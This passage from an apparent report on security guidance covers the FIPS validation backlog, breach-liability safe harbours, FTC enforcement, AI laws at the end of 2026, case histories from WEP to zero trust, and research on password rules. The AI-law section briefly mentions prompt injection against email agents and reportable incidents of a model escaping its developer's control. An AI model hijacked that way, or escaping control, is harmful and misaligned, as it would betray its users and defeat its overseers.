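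The programme's managers had hoped to clear the queue by mid-2026, according to Lawlor. They missed that target. FedRAMP counted 285 modules in review that July, though NIST's *Modules In Process List* was down to 181 by 30 November. By then laboratories and vendors were partly responsible for the delay, since about 65 of the 172 modules that NIST listed by name were waiting for one of them to answer comments or resubmit. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that review "has struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules and faster software releases. They demonstrate how laboratories could submit evidence in a format that computers can check.

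New versions of the standard also take effect slowly. The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, and NIST began accepting modules for it in September 2020. Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, could stay active until 21 September 2026, seven and a half years after the approval. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, agencies may still use those older modules in existing systems.

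### Lawsuits, the FTC and insurers

Ohio rewards companies for following security guidance but does not require them to follow it. Its law took effect on 2 November 2018, according to *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business sued by customers after a data breach can defend itself by showing that it had and followed a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171, SP 800-53, FedRAMP and ISO's 27000 series. Whether a programme is appropriate depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and what it can afford.

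The defence covers only tort claims, which allege that the business's carelessness harmed someone, and not claims for breach of contract. The business also has to prove that it qualifies. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warned that this could be difficult because many of the frameworks have no standard certification. A company would have to persuade a court with its own records and expert witnesses. Utah, Connecticut, Iowa and Texas have since passed laws that limit liability or damages for companies with recognised security programmes.

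Ohio gives businesses one year to adopt a revised framework. A defence contractor in Ohio that relied on SP 800-171 for its legal defence therefore had to move to Revision 3 by May 2025, while the Pentagon still assessed it against Revision 2. The contractor could choose another framework for the Ohio defence, but it would still have two texts to follow.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue most other US companies over unfair or deceptive practices. Its staff wrote in 2016 that NIST's framework is consistent with the FTC's approach, but that following it does not guarantee that a company is complying with the law. Ignoring guidance can still count against a company. After hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009, the FTC sued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court let the case proceed. The judges pointed out that Wyndham could have learned what the FTC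 expected from a nonbinding 2007 guidebook, whose recommendations included firewalls.

But the FTC's own orders have to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a "reasonable" security programme without defining what that meant. The FTC has written more detailed orders since then. They typically last 20 years and require an independent assessment every two years.

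Insurers ask about security before they sell a policy. Their questionnaires cover many of the same safeguards as NIST's controls, though they rarely cite the control numbers. These safeguards include backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A customer that answers incorrectly can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had greatly overstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

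### Whether compliance replaces security

Critics argue that all this makes companies work on what an assessor will check and neglect what an attacker would try. Their best examples come from encryption. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) describes how OpenSSL, a free encryption library used in many products, added post-quantum algorithms in April 2025 but received its validation only in November 2026. For 19 months, organisations that needed validated encryption could not use software that everyone else already had. They may wait even longer, because vendors have to build the new version into their products and test it. Hurst found that only 23 of 854 validation records under FIPS 140-3 covered either of the two main post-quantum algorithms.

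Rules can make every available choice a violation. FedRAMP let cloud providers whose new modules were still awaiting certification either keep the old module after its certificate lapsed or switch early to the new one. Providers had to record either choice as an open vulnerability, although the newer code might well be safer. A compulsory rule can also spread a mistake, as NIST's testing requirements did with Dual_EC_DRBG.

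Defenders of assessment reply that most organisations are far from the point where compliance holds them back. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 when a consultant would have given it -142. A rule that requires an outside assessor is meant to catch such gaps before the government shares its data. Testing also finds faults in products. According to figures NIST presented in the early 2000s, laboratories had found security flaws in about half of the 164 modules it surveyed, and vendors had to fix them before validation. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* criticises the standard but agrees with its aim, accepting that organisations have good reason to want strict control over who and what can use their keys.

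The reply is convincing for safeguards that are easy to check and change slowly, such as denying traffic by default. Proving that safeguard is little burden for a company that already uses it. The reply is weaker where the safe choice changes from month to month, because an assessor can only check against the last approved text. A higher score also doesn't show that a company suffers fewer breaches. An assessment can miss a great deal, as Hurst, who advises the security company Binarly, suggests in the title of *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* (2026). He observes that a pattern in the public validation records emerges only when one reads them together.

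### AI laws at the end of 2026

Several AI laws borrow from technical guidance in similar ways, but they do little for the security of agents.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile discusses indirect prompt injection, but a company that carelessly lets an attacker take over its email agent has probably not broken the act, so it would not need this defence.

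Colorado's AI Act of 2024 includes a similar defence, which names NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The act covers discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and it remained contested, so companies can rely on it less than on the Texas law when making plans.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. The act does not name NIST. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which can include a model escaping its developer's control, and describe how they protect unreleased models from theft. The act does not tell developers' customers how to limit what an agent can do.

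**New York's** RAISE Act follows California's law closely but takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

**The EU AI Act** makes the most use of standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. For high-risk systems, those requirements include resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, which could cover prompt injection, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already protect them against cyberattack, and can use a code of practice to show that they comply until harmonised standards exist. Those duties concern the model and its infrastructure more than an agent that a customer connects to a mailbox.

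For now, older rules therefore matter more for agents. FISMA requires a federal agency that runs an email agent to secure it as part of the system it belongs to, and a defence contractor whose agent reads controlled drawings has to meet SP 800-171. The FTC can sue a company whose careless use of an agent exposes customers' data. None of this depends on a law that mentions AI, but assessors still have to work out how a control written for users and servers applies to an agent.

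## Case histories of guidance for earlier technologies

Organisations want to use AI agents before anyone has agreed how to secure them. The same was true of wireless networks, cloud computing, containers, connected consumer devices and zero-trust networks. For each of these earlier technologies, a government body eventually published guidance, and some government later made at least part of it compulsory. The lags below are in calendar months.

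| Technology | Wide use | First major public failure | First final guidance | First binding rule | Failure to guidance | Guidance to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless networks | About 2001 | August 2001: researchers recover a WEP key | November 2002: SP 800-48 | April 2004: US Defense Department policy | 15 months | 17 months |
| Cloud computing | About 2010 | March 2009: Google Docs shares files with the wrong people | September 2011: SP 800-145 | December 2011: FedRAMP memorandum | 30 months | 3 months |
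| Containers | About 2016 | February 2018: intruders reported in Tesla's systems | September 2017: SP 800-190 | March 2021: FedRAMP scanning rules | Guidance came 5 months earlier | 42 months |
| Connected devices | About 2015 | October 2016: Mirai attack on Dyn | October 2018: UK Code of Practice | January 2020: California law | 24 months | 15 months |
| Zero-trust networks | About 2024 | January 2010: Google discloses a break-in | August 2020: SP 800-207 | May 2021: US executive order | 127 months | 9 months |

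The guidance dates are firm, but the dates of wide use are rough judgements. In October 2011, for example, NIST still called cloud computing a relatively new business model. The lag also depends heavily on which failure is counted as the first. In January 2012, hackers posted links to live video from nearly 700 home cameras made by TRENDnet. Counting from that episode instead of Mirai would lengthen the lag for connected devices from 24 months to 81. The 2004 date for the first binding rule on wireless networks may be slightly too late, because a U.S. Army policy requiring validated encryption could be older.

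### Wireless networks and the TJX breach

The first common standard for wireless networks, 802.11, included an encryption scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). WEP scrambles each packet of data with a stream of random-looking bits, which it computes from a shared secret key and a 24-bit number that the sender transmits openly. Two packets with the same number get the same stream, and an eavesdropper who captures both can cancel the stream out. There are only about 16.8 million (2^24) such numbers, so an access point sending 1,500-byte packets at its full 11 megabits per second would use them all in about five hours.

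Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner described several flaws of this kind in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* in 2001. That August, Stubblefield and Rubin reported in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP* that, with the administrator's permission, they had recovered the 128-bit key of a working network just by listening to its traffic. A longer key would not have solved the problem, because the weakness was in how WEP combined the key with the open number.

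NIST responded fairly quickly. It had a draft out for comment by July 2002, according to a personal blog post (postneo, *Other things to read when I get home*, 2002), and published the final text in November. *Wireless Network Security* (Karygiannis and Owens, 2002) explained WEP's flaws and recommended switching it on anyway, since bad security was generally better than none. For sensitive data, agencies had to add a stronger protocol, such as IPsec, because WEP did not meet the federal encryption standard. Karygiannis and Owens also thought some agencies might be wise to wait for better products. NIST could not yet recommend a replacement for WEP because the IEEE was still drafting it.

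Many agencies did little with the advice. GAO, Congress's audit office, surveyed 24 large agencies two and a half years after NIST published its guide (*Information Security*, 2005). Nine had no policy on wireless networks, 13 had no rules for configuring them and 18 offered no training. GAO also tested the headquarters of six agencies and found insecure settings and unauthorised devices at all of them, including agencies with extensive monitoring programmes. Agencies had improved when GAO looked again in 2010, but Miller's *GAO*, a news article on that audit, reported that many of the same problems remained.

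Companies were slow to change too. The retailer TJX still protected its store networks with WEP in July 2005, when an intruder got into its systems. TJX believed the intruder had entered through the wireless networks of two stores, probably in Miami. It did not discover the intrusion until December 2006. The first estimate was 45 million affected payment cards, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Annual Report to Parliament 2007* (2008) put the number at 94 million.

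TJX knew about better encryption. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention* (2007), the IEEE had recommended in June 2003 that users switch to WPA, a stronger scheme. TJX began converting its stores in October 2005 and finished in mid-January 2007. If it had started in June 2003 and worked at the same pace, it would have finished about nine months before the break-in.

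The company replied that it had converted earlier than most retailers, and the investigators agreed that few others had done so. The payment card industry's security standard did not require WPA until September 2006. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, noted (2008) that the change could be quite costly for many companies. A retailer that waited therefore saved money and still met the standard, while banks and customers would bear part of the loss from a breach. The card industry banned new uses of WEP only after March 2009 and all uses after June 2010, almost nine years after Stubblefield and Rubin's attack.

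The investigators also criticised TJX for problems that better encryption would not have solved: it kept too much customer data, failed to separate that data from the rest of its network, and monitored its systems poorly.

NIST was also slow to update its own advice. The IEEE approved 802.11i, its replacement for WEP, in June 2004. The Defense Department required 802.11i on its unclassified wireless networks in June 2006, according to Route Fifty's *New Defense wireless policy tightens security* (2006). NIST published its full guide to the new standard in February 2007.

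### A shared definition of cloud computing

Around 2009, sellers used the word "cloud" for anything from rented servers to web-based email. If an agency asked two companies to run a permits database "in the cloud", one might include patching the operating system in its price, while the other left patching to the agency. The agency could not tell which offer was cheaper overall, and if nobody installed a patch, the agency and the company it hired could blame each other.

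Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, gave buyers and sellers common terms. A cloud service has five characteristics:

- Customers can obtain computing capacity without asking the provider's staff.
- They can reach it over a network from ordinary devices.
- The provider serves many customers from a shared pool of equipment.
- Capacity can grow and shrink quickly.
- The provider meters what customers use.

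The definition also distinguishes three service models by what the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, and the provider runs the underlying equipment. With platform as a service, the customer controls only its applications and perhaps some settings. With software as a service, such as web-based email, the customer controls little beyond its user settings. Four deployment models (private, community, public and hybrid) describe who shares the equipment.

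An agency that asks both companies for infrastructure as a service is therefore asking them for the same division of work. The agency patches the operating system unless the contract says otherwise, and if it doesn't have the staff for that, it can ask for a platform instead. It can then assign the security requirements for each part of the system to whichever side controls that part.

Mell and Grance's definition was intended as "a means for broad comparisons of cloud services" (quoted in StandICT.eu's *NIST SP 800-145*) and did not prescribe any particular design. This probably made it easier to agree on, because a seller whose product lacked one of the characteristics lost only the label and did not have to change the product.

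Agencies and companies could also use the drafts before the final text came out. NIST wrote 15 drafts before publishing the sixteenth version. FedScoop's *NIST Defines Cloud Computing* dates the first draft to November 2009, but version 15 is dated 7 October 2009, so work must have started earlier. Buyers and sellers had a stable working definition for almost two years before NIST made it official, so the 30-month lag in the table overstates how long they went without help.

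The government soon used the definition in its purchasing. On 8 December 2011, 71 days after NIST published the final text, OMB required federal agencies to use FedRAMP for cloud services and referred to NIST's service and deployment models to specify which services it meant. NIST released SP 800-144, its broader guidance on security and privacy in public clouds, the next day, according to the dates on its cloud topic page. In 2015 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, created a separate purchasing category for cloud services. Sellers had to explain how each service met all five characteristics and identify its deployment model, which let buyers compare the answers point by point.

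The definition gave agencies comparable terms and made it easier to specify who was responsible for each task, but purchasing officials still had to write down what counted as doing the task properly. In 2014, inspectors general reviewed 77 federal cloud contracts and found that 42 had no detailed provisions for measuring, reporting or monitoring the provider's performance. SP 800-144 had warned that providers usually set the terms of public cloud services, so an agency with special needs would have to negotiate.

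### Default passwords, from Mirai to the law

In 2016 three young Americans wrote Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. Each infected device searched random internet addresses for other devices that accepted remote logins, then tried about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password. If one worked, Mirai's operators installed the program on the new device. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but another infected device could soon break in again unless the owner changed the password, which some products did not allow.

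At its peak, Mirai controlled about 600,000 devices. On 21 October 2016, attackers used some of them to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. The cameras' owners usually noticed nothing, so they had little reason to pay more for a secure device, and manufacturers had little reason to offer one. Advice to owners alone was therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

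Britain therefore addressed its guidance mainly to manufacturers. The government published a draft code in March 2018 and the final *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* that October. The first of its 13 guidelines was that every device should have a unique password that could not be reset to a shared factory default. Under other guidelines, manufacturers were to tell people how to report security flaws and to keep the software updated. The code was voluntary, though the government had already warned that it might legislate.

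The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and then into a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. ETSI made the password rule more precise by requiring that, once a device is out of its factory state, any password be unique to that device or chosen by the user. A manufacturer can therefore ship devices without individual passwords if the user has to choose one during set-up. ETSI also required manufacturers to generate preinstalled passwords in a way that resists automated guessing. Otherwise a company could comply by using passwords such as "camera0001" and "camera0002". In 2021 ETSI published a separate test specification that described how a laboratory could check each provision.

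Manufacturers were slow to follow the voluntary versions. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found in 2018 that fewer than a tenth of the manufacturers it checked had a public channel for people to report flaws. By 2022 the share was still only just over a quarter. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act that December, and detailed regulations took effect on 29 April 2024. They apply to most consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network, with exceptions that include most laptops.

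Under the regulations, passwords must be unique to each product or chosen by the user. A manufacturer may not base them on a simple counter or public information, and may derive them from a serial number only if it uses accepted encryption or a similar method. A company that meets the relevant provisions of EN 303 645 also complies with the UK rule, so manufacturers do not have to design for two sets of requirements. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

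Only three of the code's 13 guidelines became law, and the one on security updates became weaker. Manufacturers must state how long they will provide updates, but the law sets no minimum period. The password rule was an easy choice for lawmakers because an inspector can test it by buying two units of a product and comparing their passwords. The code also recommended that companies keep their products' attack surface small, which is much harder to check.

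A 2017 US Senate bill would have barred federal agencies from buying devices with fixed passwords for remote administration. Congress dropped that rule from the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 and asked NIST to write guidelines for the devices that agencies use. In May 2020, NIST had already published NISTIR 8259, which describes what manufacturers should do before and after selling a device. A companion document, NISTIR 8259A, lists six capabilities a device should have, such as secure updates and control over who can log in, but does not outright ban shared default passwords. Since December 2022, agencies generally may not buy or use a device that would prevent them from following NIST's guidelines, unless they grant a waiver.

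A federal buyer can adapt NIST's list to anything from a thermostat to a laboratory instrument, but a household gets no direct protection from the 2020 Act. A California law protects households more by requiring manufacturers to give each device a unique password or make users set a new one before first use. The governor signed it in September 2018, 16 days before Britain published its final code, and it took effect in January 2020. The sequence from British code to European standard to British law is a clear case of guidance becoming law, but California's legislators reached nearly the same rule without that guidance.

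It is hard to tell how much the password rules have reduced attacks. The rules apply to new products, and people keep old cameras and routers for years. Attackers can also take over devices in other ways, such as through software flaws. The operators of the Aisuru botnet recruited many of its devices this way, and in 2025 they carried out attacks dozens of times larger than Mirai's early ones.

### Containers and zero trust

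A container packages an application with the software libraries it needs, while sharing the host computer's operating system with other containers. Companies adopted containers quickly after Docker released its tools in 2013. NIST published a first draft of its container security guide, SP 800-190, in April 2017 and the final version that September. The guide covered risks in five places: the stored images from which containers start, the registries that hold the images, the orchestrators that manage many containers at once, the running containers, and the host system.

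In February 2018 the security company RedLock reported that intruders had found an administrative console for Tesla's orchestrator that required no password. They had obtained credentials for Tesla's cloud account from the console and used its computers to mine cryptocurrency. SP 800-190 had recommended tight control over administrative access to orchestrators five months earlier, but Tesla was not required to follow it.

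NIST could write the guide quickly partly because it had outside help. One of the three authors worked for Twistlock, which sold container security software, and people in such jobs know what customers get wrong. The guide recommends buying tools made specifically for containers. That advice may well be right, since older scanners often could not inspect the contents of an image, but it also served Twistlock's commercial interests. FedRAMP made some container safeguards binding in March 2021, when it required cloud providers to scan images for known flaws before using them in federal services.

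Zero trust is an approach to security rather than a product. In older networks, a user who had passed the outer firewall could often reach many internal systems without further checks. In January 2010, Google disclosed that attackers had broken into its corporate network. Later that year, the analyst John Kindervag popularised the term "zero trust" for the practice of checking users inside the network too. Google then rebuilt its own network this way and described the work in papers from 2014 onwards.

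NIST's SP 800-207, published in August 2020, describes how a zero trust network handles a request. A gateway holds the request while a "policy engine" checks who is asking, the condition of their device and how sensitive the resource is. If the engine approves the request, another component opens a connection to that resource only.

The federal mandate followed within nine months, after Russian intelligence had used a corrupted SolarWinds software update to enter several agencies. In May 2021 President Biden gave agencies 60 days to write plans for adopting zero trust, drawing on NIST's suggested migration steps. In January 2022 OMB set specific goals for agencies to meet by the end of September 2024. These included phishing-resistant logins for staff and encrypted web traffic even inside agencies' own networks. SP 800-207 had left such choices open, so agencies needed OMB's memorandum to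 know what to do and by when.

The 127 months in the table run from a famous failure of the older approach to the release of the guidance, but the guidance came early relative to adoption. In a survey that the research firm Gartner published in 2024, 63% of organisations said they had at least partly implemented a zero-trust strategy, and many of those had covered only part of their systems.

### Why some guidance came early

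Case histories cannot show that guidance prevented failures, because nobody can observe the same technology without it. WEP would probably have disappeared anyway, because from 2006 the industry group that certifies wireless products required new ones to support WEP's replacement, and people gradually bought new equipment. TJX suffered a breach while using WEP, but so few retailers had switched to the replacement that it is hard to compare them with those that had not.

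People also tend to remember guidance for technologies that succeeded. In 2010 NIST published a guide to securing WiMAX, a wireless technology that phone companies largely abandoned in favour of LTE. Few would choose it as a case history, but a fair assessment of early guidance would have to include such guides, because NIST's staff could have spent the time on other work.

With those limits, the five histories suggest that guidance can come early when practitioners already have a workable solution, as they did in the two cases where NIST moved fastest. For containers, NIST could draw on years of experience with Linux servers and on a vendor's knowledge of the new tools. For zero trust, it could draw on Google's published work. With WEP, researchers had found the flaw but the IEEE had not finished the fix, so even prompt guidance could recommend only temporary measures.

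Early guidance was also more useful when readers could act on it without waiting for anyone else. A company can put a password on its own orchestrator immediately, but the owner of a camera with a fixed password has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it, and a small retailer may have to wait for a supplier to replace its tills. The British government needed a law partly for this reason.

Binding rules followed guidance fastest for cloud computing and zero trust, because the US government was setting conditions for its own systems and could act without passing a new law. Guidance for containers came earliest relative to a public failure, but the binding rule took another 42 months, so publishing early did not by itself lead to an early rule.

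## Experiments on security rules and on how advice is written

Case histories rarely show whether guidance made a difference. But researchers can test some rules directly, by giving people different instructions and comparing what they do, or by checking a rule's predictions against real data. They have done this most often with passwords, partly because hackers have published so many stolen ones.

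### The 2004 password appendix

In December 2003, OMB described four levels of confidence in an online user's identity and asked NIST to work out which technologies suited each level, according to a NIST bulletin (2004). Six months later, Burr, Dodson and Polk (2004) published the *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, SP 800-63. In an appendix, they estimated the strength of passwords in bits of entropy, treating a password with k bits as about as hard to guess as one picked at random from 2^k possibilities.

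The calculation is easy for passwords that really are random. A keyboard has 94 printable characters, so there are 94^8, or about 6 × 10^15, possible eight-character passwords, which is about 52 bits. People do not choose at random, however. NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* therefore borrowed from experiments in which the mathematician Claude Shannon had asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. For an eight-character password such as "Summer1!", the estimate works like this:

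- The first character counts for 4 bits.
- The next seven count for 2 bits each, or 14 in total.
- A rule requiring capitals and non-letters adds 6 bits.
- A check against a large dictionary adds up to 6 more.

The total is 30 bits. A strict dictionary check should reject "Summer1!" as a simple variation on one word, but one that looks only for exact matches might accept it.

The estimate determined how many wrong guesses a system could allow. At the second of the four levels, an attacker could have no more than one chance in 16,384 (2^14) of guessing a password before it expired. For a 30-bit password, the system could therefore allow 2^30 / 2^14 = 65,536 guesses. In NIST's example, the system locks an account for 24 hours after six wrong guesses and makes users change their passwords every two years. An attacker gets 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses in that time, far fewer than the limit. The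 attacker would need about 30 years to reach the limit, so the calculation did not justify changing passwords every 90 days.

The appendix called its method a "very rough rule of thumb" and said that NIST wanted more data on real passwords, which system administrators were reluctant to share. It predicted that people would put the capital letter first and the punctuation last. It also warned that rules forcing passwords to look random would backfire because people would write the passwords down somewhere convenient.

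The formulas spread anyway. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) explained them to government readers, and NIST offered a spreadsheet for the calculation. NIST later took it down, but Woodbeck sent his saved copy to a mailing list for people who run identity systems (*Password scheme design tool*, 2011). Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues thought it unlikely that any other document had influenced password policies as much as NIST's had (*Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, 2010). A typical policy required eight characters of several types and a new password every 60 or 90 days. Administrators had been making passwords expire since at least the 1980s, so the appendix was not the only source of such policies.

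### Forced changes

Organisations make passwords expire so that an attacker who has stolen one eventually loses access. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether this works. They obtained 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which made users choose a new password every three months. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that a system stores instead of the password itself. The researchers recovered many of the original passwords by hashing guesses and looking for matches.

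They then took an old password from each of 7,752 accounts and tried to guess a later one by making small changes, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". Their program used four-fifths of the accounts to learn which changes to try first, then attacked the remaining fifth. With unlimited guesses, the program found the later password for 41% of accounts, in an average of less than three seconds for each account it broke. On a login page that allows only a few guesses, it could break 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average.

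The first figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers left out accounts for which they had no usable old password, and those users may have chosen their passwords more carefully. If the attack would have failed on all the excluded accounts, the figure would be about 31%. Forced changes also kept the simulated attacker out of most accounts, so they had some value against somebody who wanted long-term access, though none against somebody who copied the files on the first day. The researchers could not test whether expiry makes people choose weaker passwords, because they had no comparable accounts without expiry.

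People sometimes took the rule's popularity as evidence for it. In 2016 Lorrie Cranor, then the FTC's chief technologist, asked colleagues why the agency recommended frequent password changes. They replied that it must be good advice because the FTC changed its own passwords every 60 days, according to Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says*. When the agency's chief information officer asked for evidence against the practice, Cranor supplied the North Carolina study.

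### Entropy and composition rules

Weir and his colleagues had data that NIST lacked in 2004. In late 2009 a hacker stole 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and posted them online. The researchers ranked the most common passwords in a sample of five million, then tried them in that order against a separate sample of one million. For each minimum length, they calculated how many guesses NIST's method would allow at the second level. If the method was right, that many guesses should have succeeded against no more than 0.0061% of accounts.

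| Rule | NIST's estimate | Guesses allowed | Accounts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more characters | 16 bits | 4 | 0.98% |
| 8 or more | 18 bits | 16 | 2.19% |
| 9 or more | 19.5 bits | 45 | 2.92% |
| 10 or more | 21 bits | 128 | 2.63% |
| 7 or more, with 50,000 common passwords banned | 22 bits | 256 | 0.058% |

The first four rows are somewhat unfair to NIST because its guideline required a dictionary check or an equivalent at this level. The last row is a better test, and the attacker there still did more than nine times as well as NIST's method allowed. The table also suggests that banning common passwords helps much more than requiring a few extra characters.

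Entropy is a poor measure of resistance to guessing because it is an average, while attackers start with the most popular passwords. Suppose 1% of users choose "123456" and the rest choose at random from a billion possibilities. The entropy is almost 30 bits. NIST would allow 65,536 guesses at that level, but the first guess opens 1% of the accounts. The average also understates the strength of the other 99%. In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau studied the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users and replaced entropy with measures that allow for an attacker who gives up on the harder accounts.

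RockYou had no single password policy, so Weir's group simulated each rule by selecting the passwords that happened to comply with it. But people who choose a long password voluntarily may differ from people who have to. Egelman, Komanduri and colleagues (2011), in *Of Passwords and People*, avoided this problem by assigning rules to about 5,000 people online and asking them to create passwords. One rule required eight characters, including four character types, and a dictionary check, while another required only 16 characters. NIST's table gives both rules 30 bits, but the 16-character passwords were less predictable and people found them easier to use.

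Later experiments mostly supported longer passwords with fewer restrictions. Kelley (2012) tested several guessing programs and found that a long minimum length with no other rules gave excellent protection compared with the alternatives. Shay, Komanduri and colleagues, in *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?*, tested eight policies on 8,143 participants. No longer-password policy was best for both security and convenience, but several beat the traditional eight-character policy on both. Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Recommendations for Stronger, More Usable Passwords*, found that requiring several types of character may add very little protection against expert attackers and could even reduce it.

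### NIST's reversal

The studies by Zhang's and Weir's groups appeared at the same conference in October 2010. NIST revised its guideline in December 2011. Morgan (2011), in *Password scheme design tool*, noticed that the guideline had grown from 54 to 109 pages and still contained "a lot of material about password entropy". NIST also drafted a separate *Guide to Enterprise Password Management* (2009), which it never finished and retired in 2016.

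NIST changed its advice in June 2017 in SP 800-63B, part of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*. It advised against requiring mixtures of characters or periodic password changes, and required systems to check new passwords against a list of common and stolen ones. This came six years and eight months after the two studies and 13 years after the original appendix. Burr, by then retired, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of what he had written and that he had relied heavily on a paper from the mid-1980s.

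The 2017 wording still allowed the old rules, because "should not" discourages a practice without forbidding it. The current edition, published in July 2025, uses "shall not". Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a password that is the only proof of identity must have at least 15 characters, and one used with a second proof must have at least eight. Systems must force a change if there is evidence that somebody has stolen the password. The 2024 draft required eight characters and only recommended 15, as Schneier (2024) reported in *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*.

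NIST now identifies much of its evidence. An appendix, *Strength of Passwords*, cites research on leaked passwords to explain why NIST dropped composition rules. For example, someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" when a system requires a capital, a number and a symbol. The appendix is less helpful on NIST's other revisions. It does not discuss periodic password changes, and it explains why length matters but not why the minimum should be 15 characters instead of 12 or 20.

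### How long the old rules survived

Websites were slow to follow NIST's reversal. *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, 2022) examined 120 of the most popular sites five years after it. The paper found that 45% still required particular types of character and 75% failed to block the most common passwords, such as "abc123456". Only 13% followed all the relevant advice from researchers.

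A larger study suggests that sites neglected password security at least as often as they followed the old rules. Researchers at Georgia Tech automatically created accounts on more than 20,000 sites. In 2023 they reported that 75% accepted passwords shorter than eight characters and 12% accepted a single character, according to Help Net Security's *Many popular websites still cling to password creation policies from 1985*. Georgia Tech's *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* reports that between 12% and 28% of sites, depending on their popularity, used a list of banned passwords. Many of these sites had probably never followed any version of NIST's advice, so a correction from NIST would not have reached them either.

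The old text could last even longer where organisations had to follow it. Defence contractors still have to meet Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which requires them to enforce "minimum password complexity".

### Developers and their sources

Researchers have also tested how programmers use written advice. In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar and colleagues asked 54 Android developers, some of them students, to complete short programming tasks with security pitfalls, such as storing data safely and connecting to a server over an encrypted link. They assigned each developer to one of four groups. One group could use any source, while the others could use only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, only Google's official Android documentation, or only books.

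In one experiment, developers using the official documentation wrote significantly more secure code than those using Stack Overflow, but significantly less of their code worked. Only 17% of the 139 Stack Overflow discussions the developers visited contained secure code samples. A developer with a deadline will probably use whichever source gets the code working, so an agency that publishes correct but impractical advice may lose its readers to a less secure source.

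In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar and colleagues gave 256 Python programmers encryption tasks to complete with one of five software libraries. Good documentation with simple code examples helped people write working code, even with a complicated library, but did not improve security in the same way. In about a fifth of the working solutions, the programmer believed that insecure code was secure.

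The timing of advice may matter too. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski and colleagues changed an encryption library to display a warning and, where possible, a suggested fix when someone used it unsafely. Of the participants who saw the advice, 73% fixed their code. NIST cannot put a warning into every library, but it can write recommendations that library maintainers can turn into warnings.

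Programmers also tend to leave out security when nobody asks for it. Naiakshina and colleagues first tested this with 20 computer science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), then extended the study to 40. The students built the registration system for a social network, which obviously involved storing passwords. Half of the 40 were told to store them securely, and 12 of those 20 at least tried to. None of the other 20 stored them securely.

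Some students said they would have been more careful in a real job, so the team hired 43 freelance programmers, who did not know they were in a study, and gave half of them the explicit instruction. Eighteen of the 43 first submitted systems that stored passwords as plain text, and 15 of those 18 had not received the instruction. Asking for secure storage got freelancers to try to protect the passwords, but some did not know how. Eight used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, even after the researchers asked for secure storage.

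### How far the results carry over

The same team repeated the task with 36 developers employed by German companies and published the results in 2020. These developers did better overall than the students and freelancers, but the explicit instruction made a significant difference in every group. Experiments on students may therefore be useful for comparing how well different forms of advice work, but unreliable for estimating how many professionals will make a particular mistake.

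There is similar evidence for passwords. *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University* (Mazurek et al., 2013) analysed the real passwords of more than 25,000 staff and students. These passwords were more like those created in experiments under similar rules than like compliant passwords selected from leaks. That supports the experiments by Egelman's group and makes the exact percentages in Weir's table less reliable for a workplace, but the flaw in the entropy formula does not depend on those percentages.

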